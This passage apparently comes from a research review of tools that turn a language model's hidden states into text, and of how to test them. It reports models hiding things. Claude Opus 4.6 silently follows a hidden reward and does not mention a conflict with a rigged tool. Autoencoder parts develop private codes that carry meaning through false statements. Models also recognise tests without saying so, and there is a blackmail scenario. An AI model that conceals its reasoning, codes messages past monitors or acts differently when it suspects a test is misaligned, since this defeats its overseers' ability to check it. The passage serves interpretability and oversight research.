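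Forced choice needs a list of possible answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have one. It also has to pick something from the list, so it would name a word even for a model with no secret. Agreement needs no list, and labelled examples for five words were enough to choose a suitable amount of randomness. But agreement measures only consistency, so an oracle with a blind spot could give the same wrong answer 20 times. The oracles that had learned to omit a word often put high probability on a wrong one.

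A reader's score can also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering readers and found that rephrasing the question raised or lowered scores by about 10%.

### Editing the description to change the behaviour

Several tests give better reasons to believe a reader. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of a planned rhyme to fit a mouse instead of a rabbit, the model's couplet changed to match about half the time. If the description were unrelated to the model's output, editing it would probably not have such a specific effect. But the added vector came from text about a mouse, so it might have made the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned.

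Another of their experiments mostly avoids this objection. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the state at the end of the code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting vector to that state. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector of the same kind. The edit added no number to the description, so it probably worked by changing how the model represented the reward. However, the effect depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

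A successful edit supports only the part of the description that changed. The description of the rhyme also quoted lines that were not in the prompt, and the mouse experiment is no evidence for those. A vector can also change behaviour even if the original state never held what was described. Replacing the whole state with one rebuilt from the edited description is a stricter test. This replacement didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently did in Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

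Researchers can also edit the prompt and see whether an explanation predicts the result. This tests claims about the causes of behaviour, which checking a description against the text cannot do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses claims that a particular edit will change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. One such claim was that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would affect whether the model misstated the function's range. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are hypotheses that an investigator had thought worth testing, so plausibility alone does not distinguish them from the true ones.

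### Paraphrases and private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a code in which the choice or order of words carries information that a person can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that when an uninvolved model rewrote a description, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to the one produced from another state's description. These results make a code based on exact wording unlikely.

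A code based on false content would survive paraphrasing, because a faithful paraphrase preserves false claims. If the verbalizer always wrote "cat" for "dog", a French translation would use "chat", and the reconstructor could still decode it as "dog".

Dingeto found codes of this kind in all five standard training runs on the artificial texts. The reconstruction depended on certain statements even though they were false. In one case, the statement concerned a fact that hadn't yet appeared in the text when the target produced the state, so the verbalizer could not have read it from that state. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements kept their effect, which they would have lost if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

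Nobody has shown such codes in the released autoencoders, and Dingeto attributes the false details in their descriptions mainly to missing information. However, one of Anthropic's results is consistent with a mild version of such codes. Rewriting descriptions to remove contradictions made reconstruction substantially worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably reply that the rewrite removes information, but two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some false claims were probably helping the reconstructor.

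### Repetition and agreement with other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Checking for repetition helps filter out random inventions, but it is less useful against systematic errors, because neighbouring states contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all. For example, a reader that infers a nationality from a name could make the same wrong guess at every token.

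Agreement with a different method is stronger evidence. The team compared the reader's descriptions with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few active features from a large learned set. The descriptions generally agreed with the features but were often more specific, so the comparison supports the descriptions' themes more than their details.

In one case, the team could test an explanation of a whole behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its hidden states suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before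 the tool ran, and they outweighed the tool's result. The graph supports the account of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how to interpret the descriptions' references to deception, which appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer.

Linear probes can also serve as a check if the target represents the relevant facts clearly. Dingeto proposes training the target to keep chosen facts linearly decodable. On a small Pythia model with this training, a probe ranked true claims about those facts above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without it. When an adversary rewrote the descriptions to raise the reconstruction score while lying, the probe still reached 0.95, but the probe on the model without the extra training fell to 0.51. The method covers only facts chosen in advance.

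### Signs that a model suspects a test

To measure how often a model suspected a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The measure also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

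A response counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so even rare errors can inflate the rate. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, independently of the others, about 5% of responses would count as aware from these errors alone. If one in a hundred did, about 40% would. The measure can also miss awareness. In a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail an engineer, the measured rate was lower than the rate based on the model's own statements, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long.

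More realistic prompts gave an equal or lower rate on all eleven evaluations tested, though several differences were within the noise. The measure therefore depends on the prompt. But the edits also removed exam-like wording, so a verbalizer that recovered only the style of the text would show the same drop.

When the team steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector representing the concept of being tested, the measured rate moved as expected on all six evaluations. Steering keeps the prompt fixed, so the verbalizer must respond to something in the hidden states. But the team added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may have just described the vector. The result shows that the verbalizer can put this concept into words when it is present, but not how often it is present without steering.

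Other work supports the idea that models represent the difference between test prompts and ordinary user prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated the two in every model examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. But the prompts were labelled by source, so a probe could succeed by recognising a style of text.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created a label for individual prompts by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. When the model was told in the system prompt that it was not under evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every set of prompts. When it was told that it was under evaluation, the rate rose on most sets, for example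 from 5% to 94% on a collection of harmful requests.

They then tried to predict the sign from hidden states recorded before it appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the best Activation Oracle setting had a median AUROC of 0.63, and the best linear probe reached 0.66. The best result, 0.72, came from a tool that uses a linear approximation of the remaining layers to estimate which words a hidden state makes more likely. These figures are inflated because the researchers picked the best of many variants after seeing the results. The model without oracle training reached 0.58 when they chose its best setting the same way.

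The sign is an imperfect label because it responds mainly to exam-like questions and reflects a trained habit. No method was reliable, even though Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easier case than real unspoken awareness. They did not test natural language autoencoders, so it is unknown whether those would do better on individual prompts.
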